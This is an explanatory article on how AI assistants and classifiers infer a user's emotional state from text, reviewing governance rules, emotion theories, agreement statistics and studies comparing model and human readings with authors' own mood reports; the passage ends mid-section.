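# Inferring a User's Emotional State: What AI Systems Can Read from Text and Why It Is Hard to Verify

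## What it means for a system to infer how a user feels

Emotion inference from text means estimating how a writer feels from their words. Software for the task usually sorts a passage into a short list of categories such as anger, fear and joy. Chat assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude also do it during ordinary conversation, since their makers want them to respond differently to a person in crisis than to someone fixing a spreadsheet.

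Such a product includes both the model that writes the reply and a governance layer, made up of the rules, classifiers, training signals and monitoring that control what the system may say or do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly distinguishes the model from the rest of the product, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement.

Suppose someone has spent half an hour with a coding assistant and now types "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code." Many readers would guess this person is angry. Such a guess can enter the governance layer in four ways.

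### Where an inferred emotion enters

The plainest way is a written rule of the form "if the user is distressed, then do this". Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rulebook for its models, the assistant must give a supportive, safety-oriented reply when context "strongly suggests" a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. The worked example is a user who has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern and points to a crisis line. A reply that sympathises and then names hardware stores counts as a violation. (That is the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.)

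Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains more rules of this sort. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude must leave specific numbers and plans for diet or exercise out of the rest of the conversation. If someone mentions emotional distress and asks about bridges or medications in a way that could serve self-harm, Claude must withhold the information and address the distress. Yet the same prompt directs Claude to avoid claims about any user's mental state, because Claude depends on input that it "is not able to verify". OpenAI's rulebook similarly instructs its models to act on strong hints but not pretend to know what the user is going through. These instructions are compatible, since a model can act on a guess without asserting it, but they show that both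 companies know their rules rely on guesses.

A classifier is a smaller model that scans the conversation and can trigger an action by itself. Anthropic runs one for suicide and self-harm on Claude.ai. When triggered, it displays a banner with helplines and other human support. It also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, so a novelist who isn't in distress may see the banner. According to its October 2025 release notes, OpenAI has used a router that sends conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model.

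Guesses about emotion can also influence a model through training, where they are harder to see. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Anthropic bases part of that score on human preference data, meaning feedback from people about how Claude should act. A score can depend on a guess about emotion even if nobody labels the emotion. For example, if a developer counted the reply "Whatever" as evidence against the answer that came before it, the model would be learning from a guess about the user's mood.

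Finally, a company may just count words and phrases that suggest frustration. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes a word-pattern check that developers found in leaked code from Anthropic's coding tool. It looks for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks". Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that the check doesn't alter the model's replies and only shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. The check might well miss "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code", which contains none of the phrases the magazine lists, and it would presumably catch a cheerful user who writes "this sucks" about a rival product. Such errors matter less for tracking a trend, provided they stay roughly constant, but they would matter much more if the company began to use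 the count for something else. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the magazine that how a company uses such information is "a separate governance question".

### One message, five readings

At least five states fit the example message.

| State of the user | What it would call for |
|---|---|
| Anger at the assistant | Find the fault in the earlier replies, fix it, send the code |
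| Haste | The code alone, without explanation |
| Fatigue | The code, with a clear warning about any step that is hard to undo |
| A joke | The code, in the same light tone |
| No particular emotion | The code; this user writes to everyone that way |

The user gets the code in every row, but what comes with it differs, and a wrong guess can make that part unhelpful. A long apology, for example, wastes the time of someone in a hurry. Inferring anger can also trigger rules that the other states wouldn't. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about AI, quotes a line from the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 under which Claude "can insist on kindness and dignity" when a person is unnecessarily rude. A tired user who types in fragments would find that response strange if Claude mistook them for rude.

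Earlier messages help a system infer how a user feels. Three failed attempts at the same function make anger more likely, and a run of jokes makes another joke more likely. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to use context in this way, reasoning that an ordinary request can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. But context only narrows the possibilities. The assistant has only the current interaction to go on, and the user may never mention a deadline or a crying baby. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation.

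### From feeling to action

Everyday speech doesn't distinguish clearly between felt, expressed and perceived emotion. Felt emotion is what the user experiences. Expressed emotion is what their words convey, whether or not they feel it. Perceived emotion is what a reader, human or machine, takes the words to convey. A system that infers emotion uses the words to estimate what the user feels, and a rule or a person then turns that estimate into an action. Information can be lost at each of these steps, and also when the user puts the feeling into words.

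People hide some of their feelings and express others they don't have. Psychologists use the term "display rules" for cultural norms about which emotions one may show. The psychologist Alan Fridlund goes further, arguing that facial displays are moves in a social interaction, which people produce for an audience when they expect some benefit (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion*, 2018). This idea can also apply to typed text. A user who isn't irritated may write "Whatever" because curt replies have stopped the assistant from lecturing in the past.

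Readers differ in how they fill in what a text leaves unstated about emotion. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three research assistants label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. All three were women in their mid-twenties and native speakers of English, and they had read the whole book first. The two who labelled most of the text agreed on the main emotion 42 per cent of the time, or 62 per cent if any overlap between their labels counted as agreement. Across all three assistants, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.09 to 0.28 depending on the emotion. These scores probably understate agreement, because the third assistant labelled only 184 sentences and Ohman and Koufakou think the measure is poorly suited to this kind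 of task.

Some of the disagreement is also milder than a numerical measure can show. For the line "Chew it well, he thought, and get all the juices", one assistant chose disgust, anger and anticipation, while another chose anger and anticipation and wrote in "determination". Both readings are plausible. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) adds that the labels given to the same sentences also depend on the list of categories, the instructions and the amount of context. These comparisons are all between readers, but authors and readers also label the same text differently.

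A correct reading can still lead to a poor action. The label "angry" leaves out what the user is angry about, which a helpful reply would need. A classifier that triggers a banner must also turn a matter of degree into a yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off.

### Four stand-ins and no direct check

To score an inference, researchers need a record of the right answer, which they call ground truth. No such record exists for felt emotion, so they use substitutes, four of which are common.

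- Self-report is the person's own statement or rating. They have access that nobody else has, but they may misremember, lack the right word or prefer to hide the answer, and the question itself can change the mood.
- Observers rate the person or the text. They differ from one another, as the Hemingway labels show, and agreement wouldn't settle the matter, because annotators can consistently agree on a wrong label.
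- Behaviour is what the person does next. A user who closes the window on receiving the code may be delighted or fed up.
- Physiology covers signals such as heart rate and sweat. Researchers haven't settled whether different emotions have distinct bodily profiles. A chat window doesn't carry these signals anyway, and the law treats biometric data differently from text.

Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to validate a test when no available criterion fully defines the quality it is meant to measure. They called such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume is reflected in test performance. Researchers state a theory of the construct, derive from it what the test should and shouldn't correlate with, and test those predictions against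 data.

Their example is an imaginary test X that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness, .55 with how much worse they think under painful electric shocks, and .68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. None of these four stand-ins is treated as the true measure, and the support for X comes from the whole pattern of correlations. That pattern includes near-zero correlations with social class and vocational aim, which make it hard to argue that X really measures academic ambition.

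A frustration detector would need to be tested the same way. Its scores should rise after failed builds, fall after a fix, and not depend much on whether the user is typing on a phone. If they did, the detector would be measuring terseness rather than frustration, and "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" would score high just because it is short.

Cronbach and Meehl were fairly optimistic about this kind of validation. People first trusted the thermometer because the mercury rose when things felt hotter, and they now trust it over their own skin. An instrument can become more trusted than the criterion first used to check it. But the kinetic theory of heat eventually supported the thermometer, which also gave more regular results than touch did. The method requires a test's users to accept much the same theory. If one team uses "frustration" to mean a blocked goal and another uses it to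 mean a hostile tone, evidence that convinces one won't convince the other. Smith, looking back after fifty years in *On construct validity*, also holds that this kind of validation involves basic theory testing. This makes emotion a difficult case, because theories of emotion disagree about what there is to detect.

### What there is to detect

Basic-emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman did much to develop, holds that a small set of emotions, such as anger and fear, are evolved programs. Each one, when triggered, produces characteristic responses in the face, voice, body and behaviour. On this view, anger is a hidden cause that a detector infers from its effects. Critics say that studies haven't convincingly demonstrated these distinctive response patterns. Defenders reply that people regulate their emotions or feel several at once, which obscures the patterns.

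Appraisal theories explain emotion mainly by how a person evaluates events. In Richard Lazarus's version, anger accompanies a perceived slight, fear a perceived danger, and sadness a perceived loss. On this view, a detector should infer what the user thinks has happened. Text provides quite good evidence of this when users describe events, but little when they write only "Whatever".

Psychological constructionists, among them Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell, deny that emotions have the kind of hidden cause Ekman describes. They start from core affect, a simple feeling that blends pleasure or displeasure with a degree of arousal. In Barrett's account, an emotion such as fear arises when a person categorises that feeling as fear. The user in the example might be tense and displeased without having categorised the feeling as anything, so there would be no anger yet to detect. One objection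 is that this account makes it impossible for adults to be wrong about their own emotions. Among the stand-ins, self-report looks much closer to a proper criterion if Barrett is right than if Ekman is.

### Four statistics

A correlation describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of .40 therefore accounts for 16 per cent of the variation, and even the .68 between test X and the questionnaire leaves more than half unaccounted for.

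The other terms apply to detectors that give a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is how common the state is among all cases, and it has a larger effect than most people expect on how often a flag is right. In an invented set of 10,000 messages, 2 per cent of which come from angry users, a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity flags 180 of the 200 angry messages and 980 of the 9,800 others, so only about 16 per cent of its flags are right. If 30 per cent of the messages were angry, about 79 per cent of its flags would be right. Both calculations assume a reliable record of who was angry, which the stand-ins can't guarantee.

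### Accuracy, checking and action

Whether an inference is accurate, whether anyone can check its accuracy, and whether anyone should act on it are three different questions. A detector might be right about most users without anyone being able to confirm it, because its results can only be compared with another imperfect measure. A company might also be almost certain that a user is angry and still have no good reason to respond to the anger, if the user only wants the code they asked for.

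A weak inference is sometimes enough to justify action. The assistant in OpenAI's rope example doesn't know whether the user is suicidal, and many people who lose a job and need a rope are moving house. The argument for responding with concern is that an unneeded crisis message would only delay an errand, while missing a real crisis could lead to a death. The stakes are much lower when a user writes "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code", so a guess about the user's mood is justified only if it improves the reply.

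## Readers' guesses compared with authors' own labels

The most direct way to check a guess about emotion is to ask the person who wrote the text. Researchers seldom do this, because paying strangers to label text from the internet is quicker and cheaper. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload screenshots of their own posts from the past year and tick every emotion they believed each post expressed. The options were 27 emotions and "neutral". The users labelled 729 posts, 44 per cent of them text only and the rest text with images.

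Six people then used the same list to label what they thought the author of each post had expressed. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five language models did the same task from the same screenshots: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Kappa and F1

Percentage agreement is a poor measure for this task, because most posts don't express most emotions. Suppose an author marks 20 of 100 posts as sad. A reader also marks 20, but only 10 of them match the author's. The two still agree on 80% of the posts, because neither marked 70 of them as sad.

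| | Reader: sad | Reader: not sad |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sad | 10 | 10 |
| Author: not sad | 10 | 70 |

The reader and the author agree on 80 of the 100 posts, but a reader who never marked any post as sad would also agree with the author on 80.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If the author and the reader each marked 20 per cent of the posts "sad" at random, they would both say "sad" 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "not sad" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), for a total chance agreement of 68 per cent. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With an observed agreement of 80 per cent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

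F1 leaves out the 70 posts that neither person marked. It combines precision, the share of the reader's "sad" marks that match the author's, with recall, another name for sensitivity. Both are 10 out of 20 here. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so F1 is 0.5.

The reader who never says "sad" gets 0 on both kappa and F1. A reader who calls all 100 posts sad also gets a kappa of 0, but gets an F1 of 0.33 because their recall is perfect and their precision is 0.2. A reader can therefore raise their F1 somewhat by applying a label freely, which matters when comparing models with people.

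### How close the readers came

When Li and colleagues took majority votes among the people and among the models, kappa against the authors' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. So at best the readers did slightly better than the imaginary reader above, and at worst no better than chance. The averages across the 28 categories were as follows.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
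|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Demographically similar readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Demographically dissimilar readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models' lead comes almost entirely from recall. Precision is nearly the same in all three rows. For the average emotion, the author hadn't chosen more than six in ten of the labels that each group applied. The models found more of the author's emotions, but they also tended to put more labels on a post than the author had. Their lead is smaller on kappa, which doesn't rise just because a group applies more labels. The median kappa across emotions was 0.32 for the models, 0.28 for similar readers and 0.23 for dissimilar ones.

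Majority voting may also have helped the models. A majority vote among three people drops any emotion that only one of them noticed, and on at least half of the posts, the vote among dissimilar readers included none of the author's labels. The models agreed with one another more than the human readers did, so voting would have dropped fewer of their labels.

Demographically similar readers matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Readers and models all did badly on realisation, relief and neutral. The posts they all labelled well tended to name the emotion, such as "happy", or use a stock phrase for it, such as "thank you". "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled love, excitement and optimism, was harder.

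Authors labelled 6.3 per cent of their posts "neutral", and each group of human readers gave that label to about 4 per cent. The models' majority vote gave it to 0.1 per cent, or about one post in the whole set. Many of the badly matched posts were ones the author called neutral even though the wording seemed emotional. This matters for chat assistants because a user who writes "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" may also feel no particular emotion, and these models hardly ever chose that reading.

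Confusion between neighbouring emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only some of the errors. When Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven broad groups, F1 rose to only 0.54 for the models, 0.47 for readers similar to the author and 0.45 for dissimilar readers. Telling the models the author's age group, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

### What an author's label records

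The authors reported what they believed a post expressed, sometimes nearly a year after writing it. Someone who posted a cheerful holiday photo during a miserable week could correctly tick "joy". The labels therefore record expressed emotion as the author later understood it, and are weak evidence of what the author felt.

Authors can also mislabel their own posts. Researchers on the study checked every post and judged that 9.2 per cent of the authors' labels had no reasonable basis in the text. They kept these labels because nobody else can verify what an author meant. A low score may therefore reflect careless or forgetful authors as well as poor readers, and the study can't separate the two. The participants also chose which posts to submit, and they were all recruited from one platform. There were too few of them for Li and colleagues to say which demographic traits help a reader most.

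Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked 1,101 authors in the UK and Ireland to recall events that had triggered an emotion and that they had posted about. The authors chose from six emotions to label both what they felt during the event and what the post expressed. The main felt emotion differed from the main expressed one in about 10 per cent of the test posts. On these mismatched posts, F1 for the expressed emotion was 0.25 lower for readers and 0.21 lower for models than on the test set overall. The authors often left out negative emotions they had felt but rarely added new ones, and Bagdon and colleagues suggest that people may express the more socially acceptable feeling. All the participants had chosen to post about the event, so the mismatch could be larger or smaller among people typing to a coding assistant.

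### Tests of newer models

The models that Li and colleagues tested date from 2024. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded. They collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, averaging about 95 words. A chatbot helped participants write the accounts by asking questions and assembling the answers. The participants then labelled their own emotions, and five strangers read each of 500 accounts and guessed the participant's emotions. These labels come closer to felt emotion because participants were describing their own reaction to an event, not the tone of a post.

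For each account, Sun and colleagues calculated an F1 score against the writer's own labels and then averaged the scores.

| Who labelled the accounts | Negative emotions | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The models did better on negative emotions. People did better on positive ones, but their lead depends on how F1 is calculated. Pooling all the labels first gives almost identical scores for positive emotions: 0.53 for the human readers, 0.54 for Claude and 0.52 for GPT-5.2. The models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration.

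These scores are higher than the 0.40 in the 2024 comparison, but this doesn't show that models have improved. The accounts were longer than many posts, their writers set out to describe an emotional event, and the label lists differed.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether reasoning about the writer's situation would help. Each model wrote out how the writer probably saw the event, then was given that reasoning along with the account. On negative emotions, F1 fell by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and by about 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models tended to use exaggerated emotional language in their reasoning, which may have misled them when choosing labels. The writer's own reasoning didn't have this effect.

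Customer service is closer to ordinary chatbot use. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, collected 2,148 written conversations between 179 participants and human operators who pretended to be a chatbot. Participants later labelled the emotions in their first conversation. Outside annotators' labels differed notably from the participants' own, but agreement was highest on neutral, gratitude and anger. That is fairly encouraging for a company that mainly wants to know whether a customer is angry. However, the operators steered some conversations towards a bad ending, which may have made anger plainer than it is in everyday support.

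### What the writer leaves out

Readers struggle partly because the text often lacks the information they need. Bagdon and colleagues asked readers to describe the event behind each post, then measured how similar these descriptions were to the author's. Readers' F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of posts with the least similar descriptions and 0.61 in the quarter with the most similar. Models also improved, from 0.51 to 0.60, when they received the author's description of the event instead of the post. Even a better reader couldn't achieve all of this improvement from the post alone, because the post left out some of the information.

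Kruger and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, ran five experiments and found that people tend to overestimate how well they convey tone by email. Senders expected readers to catch their sarcasm more often than the readers did. Kruger and colleagues attribute this to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. A writer who intends a sentence as sarcastic "hears" it that way and has trouble imagining how it sounds to someone else.

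Their fourth experiment tested this explanation by having participants read their typed messages aloud, some in the tone they intended and others in the opposite tone. Those who used the intended tone remained overconfident, while those who used the opposite tone gave estimates of the reader's accuracy that were in line with the actual figure. Knowing the sender doesn't seem to solve the problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes three studies by the psychologists Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger in which people were poor at judging the emotional tone of emails from both friends and strangers.

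Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, applied the same idea to chatbots. They showed 327 German-speaking students recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one conversation, a student called Hannah asks how long the cafeteria will stay open, and the chatbot tells her she has another 30 minutes. In one version she gets lunch, and in the other she finds the doors locked. Both versions end with Hannah telling the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria", in the same neutral voice.

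The chatbot has no way of knowing about the locked doors. Even so, across the six scenarios, the students answered that it would take the remark as sarcastic 35.8 per cent of the time when things had gone wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent when they had gone well. A user who thinks their annoyance is obvious has little reason to spell it out. The students were aware of some of the chatbot's limits, since they themselves heard sarcasm in 82 per cent of the cases where things had gone wrong. The experiment had no human listener for comparison, so it can't show whether people expect more of a chatbot than of a person.

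### Why readers can agree and still be wrong

Five strangers who saw only Hannah's last sentence would probably all take it as gratitude. If she had found the doors locked, they would all be wrong despite agreeing with each other.

A majority vote among readers removes mistakes that differ from reader to reader, such as those caused by inattention, but not mistakes they all make because they lack the same fact or share the same assumption about a phrase. Bagdon and colleagues found that readers' labels matched one another with an F1 of 0.57 but matched the authors' labels with an F1 of only 0.47. Taking the majority label of three readers raised the match with authors only to 0.48. Readers' accounts of the event behind a post also resembled one another more than they resembled the author's.

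Language models agree with one another even more than people do. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, each labeller decided whether each emotion was present in each post. The models were unanimous on 84 per cent of these decisions on average, and people on 70 per cent. Both figures are high partly because most emotions are absent from most posts. The models may agree more because they learned from similar text, and they may have learned from it to judge emotions as an observer would. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) found that GPT-4's readings were closer to observers' judgments than to people's assessments of themselves.

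*The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (2026) compares many more systems, on 14,000 texts from seven sources. The average kappa between six prompted language models was 0.49, while the median between classifiers trained on different collections of labelled text was 0.07. The systems also differed on whether a text expressed any emotion. The project's general classifier found no emotion in 69 per cent of headlines from the broadcaster ABC, compared with 1 per cent for its news classifier and 23 per cent for the language model Llama 3.3 70B.

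If a company checks its emotion detector against a second language model, the two could agree quite often while misreading the same users.

### What an emotion classifier learns to predict

Most emotion classifiers learn from readers' labels. Several annotators label each text, and researchers combine their answers into a single "gold" label for the classifier to learn. Öhman and colleagues describe majority voting as the dominant way of resolving disagreements, and Ohman and Koufakou add that researchers often discard texts that annotators disagree on. A classifier trained this way estimates how most readers would label a text. If the test labels come from the same process, a classifier with a high score predicts readers' labels well but may not predict authors' own labels.

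Labelling a comment by vote can hide how much its readers disagreed. GoEmotions, the source of Li and colleagues' 28 categories, is a widely used collection of 58,011 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five readers. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that all the readers chose the same emotion for only 13.6 per cent of comments. For another 6.3 per cent, no two readers shared any label.

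If three readers label a sarcastic comment as annoyance and two label it as amusement, the majority label is "annoyance". A classifier that answers "amusement" is then scored as wrong, even if the writer was joking.

Inoshita and colleagues measured how closely models matched the full distribution of readers' answers, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). A small classifier trained on GoEmotions scored 0.30, while four general language models scored between 0.45 and 0.59. Training on these labels clearly brings a model closer to the readers' answers. The comparison includes no labels from the people who wrote the comments, so it can't show whether the model also gets closer to the writers' own labels.

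The general models also had a negative slant. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B chose disapproval more often than the human readers did, by 16 to 27 percentage points, and chose neutral less often, by 12 to 14 points. All four models agreed with readers most on gratitude and love, which have an obvious vocabulary, and least on approval and realisation, which depend more on context. The negative slant seems likely to matter for curt messages such as "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code".

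Readers can also disagree for several reasons. Öhman and colleagues found that some annotators apply labels more broadly than others, and that people draw the line between similar emotions in different places. Two people may also agree that an emotion is present but disagree about how strong it is. Keeping only the most common label discards this information. Ohman and Koufakou found that training models on each emotion's share of the votes makes their probabilities better reflect the spread of opinion, although models trained on single labels can score higher on F1.

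Noblet (2025), in *Annotation et modélisation des émotions dans un corpus textuel*, found that annotators agreed less on whether a passage made a judgment than on whether that judgment was favourable. Six annotators read nearly 5,000 short passages from French comments on new products, and marked whether each passage judged the product's usefulness, pleasantness, familiarity or fit with the writer's values. When they agreed that a passage made such a judgment, they also agreed strongly on whether it was favourable, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.80 and 0.93. Alpha was only 0.28 to 0.51 for whether the passage made the judgment at all. Noblet's categories are evaluations that contribute to emotion, so the figures may not apply exactly to emotion labels. But a detector that flags anger must decide whether anger is present, which is the less reliable kind of decision.

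Observers' labels may predict self-reports better when people talk about something they care about. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels of speech against the speakers' own ratings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant the speaker felt and about 0 for how activated, or aroused, they felt. The score for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. Tone of voice, which text lacks, may have helped the models.

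### What it means that models beat people

One reply is that people are no better at this task, so machines should not have to meet a standard that people don't. Employers, teachers and support staff act every day on guesses about how others feel. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models matched authors' labels more closely than human readers did. Bagdon and colleagues also found that their trained model beat individual readers, although its small lead over a majority vote was not statistically significant.

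The results support part of this argument. A researcher who replaces paid strangers with a language model probably won't lose accuracy on social media posts, and may gain some. Anyone who objects to machine inference on the grounds that an ordinary reader would do better needs evidence for that claim, and for most emotions the evidence favors the model.

But a system can beat weak readers and still be inaccurate. The human readers in the main comparison were strangers paid two dollars to label five to ten posts, and they couldn't ask the author anything or see the earlier conversation. Friends, support agents and chat assistants often can, so these scores don't show how well people or systems would do with more context. A classifier that mistakes haste for anger also affects every user who writes in that style, while a support agent who makes the same mistake affects only their own customers.

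A stronger defence of readers' labels is that a system should sometimes predict perceived emotion. The 2024 study of GPT-4 argues that an average observer's view may be more relevant for many applications when nothing is known about the individual. For example, if most colleagues would read "Fine. Whatever." as hostile, a tool that checks an email's tone before it is sent should warn the writer, even if the writer feels cheerful. An assistant deciding whether the writer needs comforting has to estimate what the writer feels, and readers' labels are much weaker evidence for that.

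## Messages and mood reports from the same people

An author's label describes the emotion a text expresses. To test whether wording reveals what people feel, researchers can ask them about their mood around the time they write, then compare the answers with the words. The usual method is experience sampling, in which a phone prompts someone several times a day to rate their current mood.

*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) combined this method with recordings of language from the same phones. Sixty Dutch speakers, mostly in their early twenties, received ten prompts a day for two weeks. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how pleasant and how activated they felt, and how angry, anxious, sad, stressed and happy they were. A special keyboard logged what they typed, how fast they typed and how long they held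 each key. After each survey, the phone asked them to spend about a minute describing aloud what they had been doing and how it made them feel.

The study collected 1,015 voice recordings from 51 people and 3,929 blocks of typing from 59 people. Each block contained everything a person typed from half an hour before a survey to half an hour after it. Software counted words in categories such as positive emotion, anger and "I".

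### Comparing people with themselves

Carlier and colleagues used a within-person design, measuring each person's ratings and word counts against that person's own averages. Suppose Ana is usually happy and uses many exclamation marks, while Ben is usually gloomy and uses few. A system that counts exclamation marks would correctly rank Ana as the happier of the two, but it might miss that Ana is having a terrible day. An assistant that adapts its replies to the user's current mood needs to detect such changes within one person.

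The significant correlations with current emotion, ignoring whether they were positive or negative, were as follows.

| Evidence | Correlation | Variation accounted for, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 0.11 to 0.25 | 6 per cent |
| Sound of the voice | 0.11 to 0.23 | 5 per cent |
| Words typed | 0.05 to 0.10 | 1 per cent |
| Typing rhythm | 0.05 to 0.10 | 1 per cent |

The highest correlation, 0.25, comes from speech that answered a question about feelings. Squaring it shows that the best single word category accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in an emotion. For typed messages, the best category accounted for 1 per cent, and no category of emotion words was significantly correlated with mood. People typed less and used "I" less when they felt better, and they typed more when they were angry. The result for anger gives some reason to doubt a detector that labels "Fine.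 Whatever. Just give me the code" as angry because it is short, although the word count covers an hour of typing, not a single message.

Carlier and colleagues also tried to predict emotions from several features at once. They fitted models to 80 per cent of the observations and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. Their measure, predictive R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The best result was about 0.11, for happiness, from a model that used only speech. Models that used only typing scored between −0.02 and 0.02.

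Some of this weakness comes from the software. It recognised 87 per cent of spoken words but only 54 per cent of typed ones, because people used abbreviations and made typos. It also counted "not too happy" as a positive emotion word plus a negation. But the participants had also been asked to talk about their feelings in the recordings, and not in the typed messages.

### Prompted stories and ordinary conversation

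Munin, Ong and colleagues found the same contrast in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (2025). They scored texts with five dictionaries (lists of words with emotional meanings) and compared the scores with people's own ratings in three settings.

In the first, 602 people wrote about a time they had socially rejected someone, and rated the emotions they remembered feeling. Correlations between positive wording and positive feeling ranged from 0.07 to 0.20. In the second, 49 people spoke to a camera for about two minutes at a time about some of the best and worst events of their lives. They then watched the recordings and continuously rated how they had felt. The correlations were much higher, from 0.51 to 0.64. In the third, pairs of strangers got to know each other over video for about half an hour. Munin and colleagues analysed two samples of these conversations,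 totalling more than 3,000 transcripts, and found no significant link between wording and self-report that held in both.

They offer two explanations. First, the ratings may be inaccurate, because people who rate a half-hour conversation with a single number tend to give too much weight to its most intense moment and its ending. Second, wording may track feeling when a researcher asks for an emotional story but not in ordinary talk. The study can't show which is right. Cheerful wording correlated with happier faces in the conversations (0.06 to 0.26), which might suggest that the ratings were at fault. But people being polite to a stranger smile and choose pleasant words whatever they feel.

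The choice of stories probably matters too. The two-minute recordings included very good and very bad events, and only those with a clear emotional narrative were kept, so their words could reflect a wide range of feeling. The rejection stories were all about an unpleasant kind of event, and their writers were rating a memory.

Most chats with an assistant resemble Carlier and colleagues' typed messages and the conversations between strangers more than they resemble the recorded stories. The user wants something done, and nobody has asked how they feel. In other chats, a user might describe a breakup at length. Emotion inference is therefore likely to vary a lot in accuracy within one product, and a company that tests its detector on heartfelt stories will learn little about how it handles requests for code.

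### Tests of language models

Word counts are a crude tool, whereas a language model can understand "not too happy". Four tests from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on whether better tools can infer mood from messages more accurately.

*Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the earlier voice recordings. In 12,285 short recordings, 934 people, mostly young students in the United States, described their situation, thoughts and feelings. For contentment, a model based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, reached a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.33 for word counts from the same transcripts. When the researchers masked words such as "happy" and "angry", the language model's correlations fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, so it was also using less direct clues. They tested their models on people whose data the models hadn't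 seen, so the correlations mix differences between people with changes within each person.

Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, measured differences between people separately from changes within each person. Each day, 108 people recorded a one-minute diary about the day's most significant event, including how they felt, and completed an 81-item questionnaire at the end of the day. Six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the diary transcripts for five kinds of psychological difficulty, and the researchers averaged the models' scores. Correlations between these scores and the questionnaire results averaged 0.42 between people and 0.28 within people. The strongest within-person correlation, 0.43, was for negative affectivity, which covers states such as worry and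 is the closest of the five to an emotion.

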